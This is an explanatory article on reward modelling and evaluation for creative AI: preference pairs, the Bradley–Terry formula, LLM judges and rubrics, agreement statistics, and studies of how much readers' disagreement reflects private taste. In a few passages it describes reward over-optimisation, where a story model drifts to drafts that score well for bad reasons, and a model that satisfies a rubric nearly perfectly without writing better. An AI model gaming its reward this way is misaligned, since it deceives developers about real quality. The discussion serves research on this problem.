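# Turning the differing tastes of individual users into reward and evaluation signals for creative AI

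## How creative AI is trained on human judgements

Creative AI systems write stories, make images or design web pages on request. Most are either large language models, which produce text, or image generators, which work from a written description. Developers first train the model on large collections of existing text or pictures, from which it learns what stories and pictures tend to look like. It does not learn which of two competent stories a reader would prefer, so developers also collect human judgements and use them to train the model further and to evaluate it.

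A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem, but a short story has no correct answer, and readers with different tastes judge the same story differently. The problem of personalised reward is how to turn these conflicting judgements into a signal that a machine can learn from, and how much that signal should differ between users.

### From two drafts to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for somebody else. The model can roughly follow the request because it has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate good responses to example requests. It picks its words partly at random, so asking twice produces two different drafts. Draft A is spare and never explains the letter, while Draft B is warmer and wordier, and the letter reaches the person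 it was meant for. A person reads both drafts and picks A.

The record of that choice (the request, the two drafts and the pick) is called a preference pair. Developers ask people to pick because picking is much easier than writing. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no right answer, but people can say which of the two poems is better even if they couldn't write the better one.

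Nobody can read every draft that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, a separate model that takes in a request and a draft and returns a score. The usual construction, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe in a survey for statisticians, starts from a pretrained language model and swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, ties those numbers to people's picks:

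P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts. If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that a person will pick A 73% of the time. For a difference of 2 it predicts 88%, and for a difference of zero it predicts an even split. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every score would change none of them, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own.

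Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Less probable picks lead to larger adjustments. If the model currently gives A a 73% chance, the fit widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 0.27 if the person picks A, and narrows it with a strength of 0.73 if the person picks B. Developers hope that, after many thousands of pairs, the scores will also hold for drafts that nobody has read.

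Then comes reinforcement learning. The story model writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score freely, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for readers, and a story model that drifts far enough will find drafts that score well for bad reasons. (This is over-optimisation: the score rises while real quality falls.) What the algorithm maximises is therefore

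average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the story model on the preference pairs themselves, making the chosen draft more likely relative to the rejected one. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, with a draft's score replaced by how much more likely the trained model is to write that draft than the starting model was.

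*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers the whole pipeline for story-writing, from collecting human judgements to training the story model. Professional screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs of drafts, and the team added pairs on which several language models agreed. The team then tested its reward models on 500 pairs that screenwriters had also judged. A plain Bradley–Terry scorer matched the screenwriters' choices 54.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A reward model that writes out an analysis of both drafts before naming a winner reached 68.3%. Human evaluators compared the story model trained on that reward with the version it started from, over 300 new requests. They preferred the trained version in 72.4% of comparisons and the earlier one in 17.5%, so an imperfect reward can still improve a story model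 considerably. The 68.3% is harder to interpret because it reflects both the reward model's mistakes and any disagreement among the screenwriters.

### Judges, rubrics and agents

Collecting human picks is slow and expensive, so many developers now use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model instructed to grade a draft or compare two. The instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way of turning a rubric into a reward. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. If "follows the request" has a weight of 3, "keeps one point of view" 2 and "ends with a surprise" 1, a draft that meets every criterion except the surprise scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the weight on surprise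 is raised to 5, the same draft scores 0.5. In creative work, choosing the weights is partly a matter of taste.

More accurate judgements can also be less useful for training. Zhang and colleagues compared met-or-not verdicts with marks from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. Training on marks produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Yet with the stronger of the two judges, marks matched the reference labels less often than the verdicts did. Those labels came from a majority vote of three larger models. Marks probably worked better for training because they produce fewer ties, and a training algorithm that compares a batch of drafts learns nothing when all of them earn the same reward.

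A story model can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without writing better fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a small language model's rubric reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained version, as judged by GPT-5.2, did not consistently improve. Training worked better when a frozen copy of the starting model compared drafts in pairs, one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half of the total weight. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

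LLM judges also have biases. Arena, a company that runs a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' outputs, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

All of this gets harder when the work is long. A creative agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, drafting and revising over many steps. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) built one that writes stories of up to 100,000 words. It starts with a fixed outline and then writes chapter by chapter, updating a record of each character's situation, past events, and what the story has set up but not yet resolved. It can search or reread earlier chapters and correct errors in them. Ratings by LLM judges showed no noticeable drop in consistency or writing quality as the stories grew.

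A judge that reads a whole 50,000-word story misses many of its contradictions. As a result, the apparent error rate of an earlier version of the agent dropped by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, although the writing had not improved. To get a fair count, Wan and Chen had to include only contradictions that surface in about the last 10,000 words. A human reader would need most of a working day to read the longest of these stories once. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too difficult, long or plentiful for people to check unaided.

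### Training, choosing and ranking

Training is the most powerful use of a preference signal because it changes everything the model produces afterwards. It works for images as well as prose. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million pairwise votes from its visitors, combined with rubric rewards. This moved one of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard.

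A developer can also leave the model as it is and use the signal to choose among its outputs. In best-of-N selection, the model writes several drafts, for example 16, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a story reward model for this purpose on about 100,000 preference pairs. On the paper's test, the model picked the preferred story out of four 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best existing model and 25% for guessing. For most of the test stories, four language models ranked the stories to determine which was preferred, and people then verified the result. When human annotators ranked 16 drafts for each of about 100 premises, the drafts that the new reward model selected usually ranked higher than those that the other models selected.

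The last use of human judgements is to rank whole models. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn votes into a ranking of models in the same way as it does for drafts. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, this is how Arena scores models on the board where users compare websites built by two models. On the creative-writing board that Arena (2026) dated 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, four ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On the conventional chess-rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of votes. Which of the two writes better stories for a particular reader therefore probably depends far more on that reader's taste than on the models' ranking.

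A signal that serves one of these uses well may serve another badly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of general skills such as factuality, mathematics and safety. They found that a reward model's accuracy closely tracks how well it works for best-of-N selection, but is a much weaker guide to how well it works for training. A high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

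### Where the individual disappears

The Bradley–Terry formula contains a score for draft A and a score for draft B, but no term for the reader. As Liu and colleagues put it, the standard model assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism.

In the lighthouse story, if 73 of 100 readers always prefer the spare draft, 27 always prefer the warm one, and each makes one pick, the fitted difference in scores is 1. The difference is also 1 if all 100 readers are mildly torn and would each pick the spare draft 73% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish the two groups, though 27 people in the first would be happier with the warm draft every time. If the readers split evenly, the difference is zero, the same as if no reader had a preference.

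Training can then greatly amplify the majority's preference. Under the objective with the distance penalty, the best attainable story model multiplies its original odds of writing A over B by e^(difference/τ). If it was equally likely to write either, then with τ at 1 it now writes the spare version 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of readers who want it. With τ at 0.2, the odds become about 148 to 1, and the 27 readers who prefer the other ending will almost never see it unless they know to ask for it.

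One common fix gives each annotator a reliability number β, which multiplies the difference in scores. This helps with careless annotators, but all annotators still share one set of scores, so a reader with consistent minority tastes appears unreliable, or even contrary.

The data often cannot support modelling individual tastes because it does not show who chose what. Only about 6,000 of the 100,000 pairs in *StoryAlign* compare two human-written stories by their popularity with readers, measured by total readership counts. Most of the others rely on the assumption that a human-written or human-guided text is better, or on a language model's choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward reflects their particular annotators and may miss other aesthetic and cultural perspectives.

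The omission goes back to the start of the field. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out reward modelling as a research programme at the AI company DeepMind, including the idea that AI assistants might help a person judge work as long as a novel. The paper considered "aligning a single agent to a single user". It explicitly left out of scope whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different users, though it called both questions important. A formula without a term for the judge is adequate when the same person makes every judgement, but developers then kept the formula while using data that contained the judgements of many people.

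Anyone building a reward signal for creative work must first decide whose taste it should estimate. A pooled reward uses one model for everybody. It can learn from every available judgement, but it treats differences in taste as noise around a common score. Separate rewards for groups of like-minded users keep some of those differences, provided the builder can find the groups. A personal reward scores the same story differently depending on the reader. It could keep all the differences, but it has to learn each person's taste from the judgements that person is willing to give, which may be few.

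## Measuring how much of a disagreement is taste

A personal reward is worth building only if people's disagreements largely reflect taste. If they come from haste, boredom or misclicks, there is nothing personal to learn, and a pooled reward that averages out the errors will work just as well.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish the two groups of lighthouse readers. The first is split 73 to 27 by firm preferences, while every reader in the second is mildly torn, with a 73% chance of picking the more popular option. In either group, two readers drawn at random make the same pick about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so recruiting more readers won't tell the groups apart. Asking the same readers again a week later will, because everyone in the first group repeats their pick, but only about 61% of the second group do. A pooled reward can predict at most 73% of the picks in either group.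 A personal reward could predict all of them in the first group, but still at most 73% in the second.

For ratings, psychologists make the same separation by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + judge + (judge × item) + error

The item term is how far above or below average the judges as a group rate this draft, so it captures shared standards. The judge term is how lenient this judge is across all drafts. The judge × item term is taste, meaning how much more or less this judge likes this draft than the first three terms predict. Error is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same draft again. Researchers estimate the variance of each term and express it as a share of the total.

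The terms a study can estimate depend on the judgements it collects. With one judge per item, all the terms are mixed together. Several judges per item isolate the item and judge terms but leave taste and error combined. Separating those two requires repeat judgements of the same item by the same judge. Ratings on separate criteria can show whether people disagree about legibility or about beauty, which hints at the cause of a disagreement but doesn't measure error. Repeat judgements understate error when judges remember their first answers, and they count a real change of mind as error.

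### Two agreement statistics

Most studies of creative AI use several judges, no repeats, and a coefficient of agreement. Two common ones are Kendall's W, which works on rankings, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can work on the ratings themselves. Suppose three judges rate four drafts from 1 to 5:

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 (1st) | 4 (2nd) | 3 (3rd) | 2 (4th) |
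| Judge 2 | 4 (1st) | 3 (2nd) | 2 (3rd) | 1 (4th) |
| Judge 3 | 2 (4th) | 5 (1st) | 3 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) |
| Sum of ranks | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Kendall's W measures how far apart the rank sums lie, compared with how far apart they would lie if all the judges agreed:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their average. The average is 7.5 and the differences are −1.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so S is 17 and W is 204/540, or 0.38. If all three judges had ranked the drafts identically, W would be 1.

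A W of 0.38 among three judges is close to no agreement, because m judges who rank at random produce an average W of 1/m, or 0.33 for three judges. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is less misleading. It equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.07 here.

Krippendorff's alpha has a correction for chance built in:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same draft, here 3.0. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, here 3.21. Alpha is therefore 0.07. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Krippendorff's convention is to require at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

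The two statistics can differ widely. Without the third judge, W is 1 because the first two rank the drafts identically, but alpha is only 0.71 because one of them scores every draft a point lower than the other. Alpha also falls when all the items are about equally good, since the expected disagreement then shrinks towards the observed disagreement. Neither coefficient shows whether the third judge has unusual taste or wasn't paying attention.

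### Professionals judging images, pages and videos

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) set out to separate shared standards from taste in commercial creative work. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI output in five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The requests, adapted from professionals' own prompts and media, followed a job through three stages: finding a direction (ideation), developing it (mockup) and making small corrections to nearly finished work (refinement).

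For each request, a judge compared the outputs of four unnamed models in all six pairings and picked the better output in each. The judge then rated every output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (whether it follows the brief), usability (whether a professional could really use it), and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks). The researchers expected the most agreement on prompt adherence and the least on visual appeal.

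The paper reports that judges agreed about illegible text and broken layouts but diverged on technically sound work. One advertising image received visual-appeal scores from 1 to 4. One judge found it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. But the paper's tables break down the agreement coefficients by model and stage, not by rating scale, so they do not show how much agreement differed between scales. The scales also overlap. By the refinement stage, usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.82, so judges who liked the look of something tended to call it usable as well.

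Agreement also changed between stages. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 at ideation to 0.436 at mockup and 0.549 at refinement. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293, then recovered slightly to 0.333. With about five judges per domain, chance alone gives a W of 0.2. These values correspond to average correlations between two judges of roughly 0.18, 0.30 and 0.44 for advertising images, and 0.36, 0.12 and 0.17 for landing pages.

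The judges' comments suggest why. In advertising, typography rose from 3% of mentions at ideation to about 34% at refinement, and people can agree on whether a headline is readable. In the first round of landing pages, one model won 80% of its comparisons. By refinement, all four models produced acceptable pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and judges increasingly gave personal preference as their reason.

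That account of taste taking over is plausible, but the numbers alone can't establish it. The four models' ratings for landing pages did not differ significantly at mockup or at refinement. When four pages are equally good, W falls whether the judges follow their tastes or choose at random. The comments are evidence of taste, but people can give sincere reasons for a choice they would not make again, and nobody in the study judged the same comparison twice.

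The alphas are harder to defend. Hopkins and colleagues computed one for each model in each domain and stage, 60 in all. Twenty-two are below 0.1, including 12 below zero, and only one is above 0.667. They are low partly because each alpha covers a single model's outputs, which may differ little in quality, and a narrow range of quality lowers alpha. Careless rating would also produce low alphas.

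The panel is also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and the amount of data is uncertain. The paper reports 5,940 pairwise judgements, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, while the released files hold 3,174, 2,116 and 2,247. Some of the gap in ratings may come from how they were counted, because each released record covers three scales. The gap in pairwise judgements is harder to explain. If 28 people each judge six requests at each of three stages, with six pairings per request, they make 3,024 comparisons. That is close to the released total, so about 3,000 is the safer figure for pairwise judgements.

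All the authors are affiliated with Contra, the freelance network that supplied the judges. Contra has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI developers need professionals' varied judgements. The benchmark is still good evidence that agreement depends on the stage and kind of work, but it does not show how much of the remaining disagreement is taste.

### Readers of fiction

Some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction to human writing, and others find the reverse. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) proposes that the studies disagree because their readers have different preferences. It combines five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, including business students, crowd workers, literature students and critics.

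They first measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, swings in sentiment, and how predictable the text is to a language model. They then turned each reader's ratings into pairs of stories and trained a separate random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) for each reader. It used the differences in features to predict which story in a pair the reader had rated higher. Finally, they recorded how heavily each reader's model relied on each feature and grouped readers with similar profiles.

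Two groups emerged, although the grouping used no information about who was an expert. One consists mainly of lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability, sentence complexity and vocabulary. The other consists mainly of critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional movement. Verdicts on AI differed accordingly. Business students preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time, literature students 23.0%, and two panels of experts 13.1% and 2.2%. (The AI texts came from models up to GPT-4, so these percentages say little about current ones.)

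The design cannot fully support this explanation because the groups of readers never judged the same texts. The business students compared film synopses of about 80 words, written either by a small language model or by ordinary writers. The experts who chose AI 2.2% of the time were comparing its writing with stories from *The New Yorker*. A feature that barely varies within a set of texts can't influence anyone who reads that set, so the method may have grouped readers partly by which texts they read rather than by their tastes. The results for the literature students do point to real differences between readers, because these students all judged stories written from the same prompt and still split between the two profiles. However, each of them rated only 13 stories, so their individual models are rough.

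Expertise is probably not the main divide between readers. *Different routes to liking* (Mak, Faber and Willems, 2022) pooled three experiments in which 270 people, mostly students, read published Dutch short stories and rated how much they liked them and how sad, funny, suspenseful, interesting or beautiful they found them. For every reader, higher ratings for interest and beauty went with higher ratings for liking. Sadness had almost no effect on average, 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, but the effect varied between readers with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the effect follows a bell curve, roughly four readers in ten like a story less the sadder they find it, and the rest like it more. A reward model trained on these readers' pooled ratings would give sadness almost no weight, which is wrong for many of them. Neither reading habits nor knowledge of authors explained the differences,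 so a developer could not have sorted these readers by asking how much they read.

Readers with literary training do agree with each other more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient for choices between categories. Readers with a master's degree in fine arts reached 0.41 to 0.67 when choosing between passages, while college-educated general readers reached only 0.08 to 0.26. General readers may have more varied tastes, or they may read less carefully. Without repeated judgments from the same readers, both explanations fit equally well. Agreement among the trained readers also doesn't prove that they are detecting quality everyone would recognise, because they may have learned the same taste from similar training. The item term in the equation always means "shared by these judges", and a panel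 of experts can agree closely on a verdict that most of the eventual users would reject.

How much readers disagree also depends on the text. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish fiction, literary experts agreed most about the two pieces by an expert author. Accomplished work may leave less room for dispute, but two pieces are too few to tell.

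Judges can agree on a total score while disagreeing on individual criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined how three literature undergraduates scored 30 Korean argumentative essays on 16 criteria. The judges' agreement was 0.605 on the total score, where 1 is perfect agreement, but between 0.091 and 0.185 on the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing. Essays by language models scored an average of 18 points out of 100 higher than the students' essays, and nearly half of that lead came from spelling and register. The students' essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where the judges agreed little. The study had only three judges, and argumentative essays are very different from fiction. Still, a developer who trained on the total score would have a fairly reliable signal, but much of it would reflect spelling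 and register.

People's shared standards extend beyond spelling and legibility to qualities that a rubric may fail to convey. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,200 concepts by having one language model label texts and a second try to work out the rule from the labels. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain hard to convey however capable the models became. Yet human judges showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of these concepts.

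### Studies that asked twice

Psychologists who study beauty have run the experiment that research on creative AI mostly lacks. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. They asked about half to give their own taste and the others to ignore it and judge what people in general would like. The table gives the shares of the total variance; small session effects make up the rest.

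| | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (item) | 15.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% |
| Private (judge × item) | 46.5% | 38.2% | 25.7% |
| Leniency (judge) | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% |

For the paintings, private taste was about three times as large as shared taste and twice as large as error. For faces, shared taste was larger. The middle column matters to anyone who writes instructions for annotators, because asking people to set their own taste aside is an obvious way to get cleaner data. Among the women who received that instruction, private taste was 8 percentage points lower, but shared taste was only 2 points higher and error was 8 points higher. They seem to have swapped their own preferences for guesses. (The study gives no margins of error for these shares, so small differences deserve caution.)

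Averaging can hide this disagreement. For the paintings, ratings from pairs of women correlated at only about 0.2 on average, yet Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how reliable a group's average is, was 0.92. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports the same pattern for a large set of photographs. The average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but one participant's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. A developer who checks only that the average score is stable would see that the data is excellent for predicting the average but miss how much individuals disagree.

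People agree much more in their ratings of faces than of artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites figures for how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. In its own experiments, agreement on films of dance and of landscapes mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.55. People apparently agree more about natural things than about artificial ones, and creative AI mostly produces artificial ones.

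Private taste also plays a large part in how people judge performances. For *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 trained singers singing and speaking the same material in five styles. In two sessions, 62 people rated how much they liked the recordings. Preferences were highly individual in every style, though listeners agreed more about lullabies and opera arias than about pop songs. The singers people liked most on average also changed with the style. Agreement between the styles' average ratings was 0.52, well below the 0.8 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for high consistency. Even an average score learned from one kind of performance may therefore be a poor guide to another.

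None of these percentages carries over directly to AI output, because the split between shared and private taste depends on the test as well as on the people. According to *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, the shared part grows when the items are more varied and when people must answer yes or no instead of using a scale. If the same holds for creative work, a dataset that compares strong models with weak ones will make people's tastes look more alike than they are. As models improve and stop producing the worst outputs, a larger share of the remaining disagreement should be private, which fits the landing page results.

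A developer can use two correlations to estimate how much of the stable variance in ratings is shared and how much is taste. The shared fraction is roughly the average correlation between two judges divided by the average correlation between a judge's first and second ratings. For the paintings that is 0.20 divided by 0.71, or 28%, close to the 26% from the full analysis. For the landing-page mockups, only the correlation between judges is available, about 0.12. If designers' repeat ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with their first ones, more than 80% of the stable variance would be taste, and a personal reward model would have a lot to learn. If that correlation were 0.2, the stable variance would be much smaller, only about 40% of it would be taste, and most of the disagreement would be error that no reward model could predict.

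## Choosing between written criteria and learned judgement

Even where people's tastes agree, a developer has to decide how to turn their shared preferences into a reward. The developer can write criteria for an LLM judge to apply, or collect people's choices between texts and train a reward model on those choices and the texts themselves. A rubric is cheap, readable and easy to change, but it rewards only qualities that someone has put into words. A trained model may pick up qualities that nobody has named, but it may also pick up incidental patterns in the data that are unrelated to quality.

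### Three predictions of the same votes

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, set out to measure how much written criteria miss. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, which appeared in October 2026, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, arranged as 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: fiction, humour, journalism, academia, law, mathematics and coding. The team gathered decisions that people had already made, such as readers' votes, moderators' removals and editors' selections, rather than collecting new ratings.

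The paper divides the preference for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is what a program can check, such as how a story is divided into paragraphs. A is what someone can describe to an LLM judge, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". T is whatever else a model can learn from the texts and the decisions, and ε is "noise & personal preference".

The team estimates the first three parts by training three predictors, each with access to more than the one before. The first uses only the results of programs. The second also uses an LLM judge's scores on written criteria. The full model, an 8-billion-parameter language model, reads the text itself and learns from the recorded decisions. The articulability gap is how far the full model outperforms the second predictor.

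The comparison's setup favours rubrics. Four automatic search methods propose criteria, for example by showing a language model liked and disliked texts and asking how they differ. The team then refines the wording of each criterion and learns its weight from the data, two steps that most developers who write a rubric skip.

For fiction, the main task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. The predictors must distinguish stories with a score of at least ten votes from those with fewer. Each predictor's result is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs reached 0.609. Adding written criteria raised this to 0.650, and to 0.665 after a longer search for criteria. The full model reached 0.792. At their best, the programs and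 criteria together therefore achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

Some of the full model's lead came from cues that the researchers consider spurious. They listed 70 for this task, including the number of blank lines, very short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. They then subtracted the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict, which lowered the result from 0.792 to 0.737. For the criteria, they added the cues instead, which raised the result only from about 0.67 to 0.69. So the corrected full model still beats the uncorrected criteria by 0.07, and the criteria's share rises from 57% to about 70%.

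The correction could be too harsh, because some readers may enjoy short, choppy paragraphs, and it would then remove part of their taste. It could also be too lenient, because the data does not record who wrote each story, so the full model may recognise the style of popular authors whose followers upvote everything they post.

Fiction is also one of only three tasks, out of the 13 that received this correction, where the full model stayed above the criteria. In the other ten, it fell to their level or below. Spangher and colleagues regard those ten as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious cue. That is fair, but it means the evidence for a gap is much stronger for stories than for most of the other fields.

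Could a longer rubric close it? Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the result for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. The researchers also bounded what further searching could add, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

remaining gain ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.002 and 60% of its proposals were new, the limit is 0.003. This limit assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. When the team cut its searches short at 30 different points and checked what came later, the limit held every time. Better prompts for the judge added at most 0.05 on any task. However, no editor or novelist wrote a rubric for the study, and one might name something that the automatic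 searches missed.

The criteria overlook some qualities that the full model rewards. Over 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For example, both predictors ranked the same 22 stories for a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had full marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth.

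The full model has a modest advantage when judged against real votes. When the two picked different stories for the same prompt, readers had preferred the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the other pick.

None of this measures individual taste. The equation puts personal preference in the same term, ε, as noise such as misclicks, and vote totals do not show who voted for what, so the disagreement that a personal reward would learn from is lost. A large articulability gap therefore means that a crowd's *shared* taste is hard to put into words, but it does not show how much its members' tastes differ.

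### Editors' lists and crowd votes

The gap disappears on the Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories that a guest editor picks each year from a longlist. There the criteria reached 0.605, while the full model reached 0.593, or 0.559 when given only the text.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that this reflects how people decide. Editors have to defend their selections, so they tend to favour reasons they can state, whereas a crowd can develop norms that none of its members could explain. Across all fields, expert selections had the smallest gaps and community votes the largest, and gaps tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (correlation 0.46).

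The Wigleaf results have simpler explanations. Every story had already impressed an expert enough to reach the longlist, so the differences in quality are small. Programs alone reached 0.573, and the improvement from adding criteria could be chance. The full model also had only 1,246 stories to learn from, compared with nearly 77,000 for the forum votes. On the forum data, it gained about 0.03 with each doubling of the training set and was still improving at the full size, so it may not have had enough Wigleaf stories to learn what the editors liked.

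Academic papers allow a fairer test because the researchers could study different kinds of decision on the same collection of abstracts. Criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about selection for a conference talk or spotlight, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The order fits their explanation, but the differences are small. Most of the contrast between Wigleaf and the forum is probably due to the data rather than to editors being especially good at explaining their choices.

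Written criteria can also do worse than the full model because communities disagree about which criteria matter. One task was to predict which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit communities, including one for horror stories and one about books. With a single set of weights for all four, the criteria scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. Fitted to the books community alone, the criteria scored 0.837, so much of what had seemed impossible to articulate was a difference between the communities' rules.

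The same might be true of the votes on stories. Fitting separate weights to different kinds of story left the gap unchanged, at about 0.125, but all readers of a given kind still shared the same weights. If readers of the same horror story want different things from it, only data on individual readers would show that.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Two benchmarks appear to support opposite conclusions about whether a standard reward model, which outputs only a score, can learn literary taste at all.

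Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also took the stories for *LitBench* from r/WritingPrompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. Raw upvotes are misleading because earlier posts have more time to collect them and longer stories tend to get more. The team therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later, and removed pairs until the preferred story was as likely to be shorter as longer. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 newer ones.

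The best standard reward model picked the preferred story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 56–60% for small open models. Controls such as the one for length mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length control levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured the longer story.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, to remove a different set of clues. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in English and Chinese, across eight genres from poetry to advertising. An automatic filter discarded those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed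 on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. On the resulting 1,800 pairs, four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, both close to guessing.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models |
| Source of the preference | Upvotes | Trained annotators' scores |
| Main controls | Posting time, length | Grammar, facts, following the request |
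| Standard reward models | 78% (best, after training on the same forum) | 52.7% (average, without such training) |
| Best prompted judge | 73% | 68.7% (English) |

Training explains much of the difference. The reward models in *LitBench* were trained on tens of thousands of choices by the community whose choices they had to predict. The ones tested on WritingPreferenceBench came from other projects, and one of them was built to grade mathematics. Nobody trained a standard reward model on this benchmark's kind of judgement, so the 52.7% result does not show that such a model couldn't learn it.

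The controls explain some of the rest. Removing faulty texts removes the differences that general reward models detect best. *LitBench* controls only for timing and length, so a model trained on the forum can use every other difference, including grammar, clarity and layout. CreativePreferences found that spurious cues explained part of the full model's success on votes from this same forum, so part of the 78% probably comes from them too.

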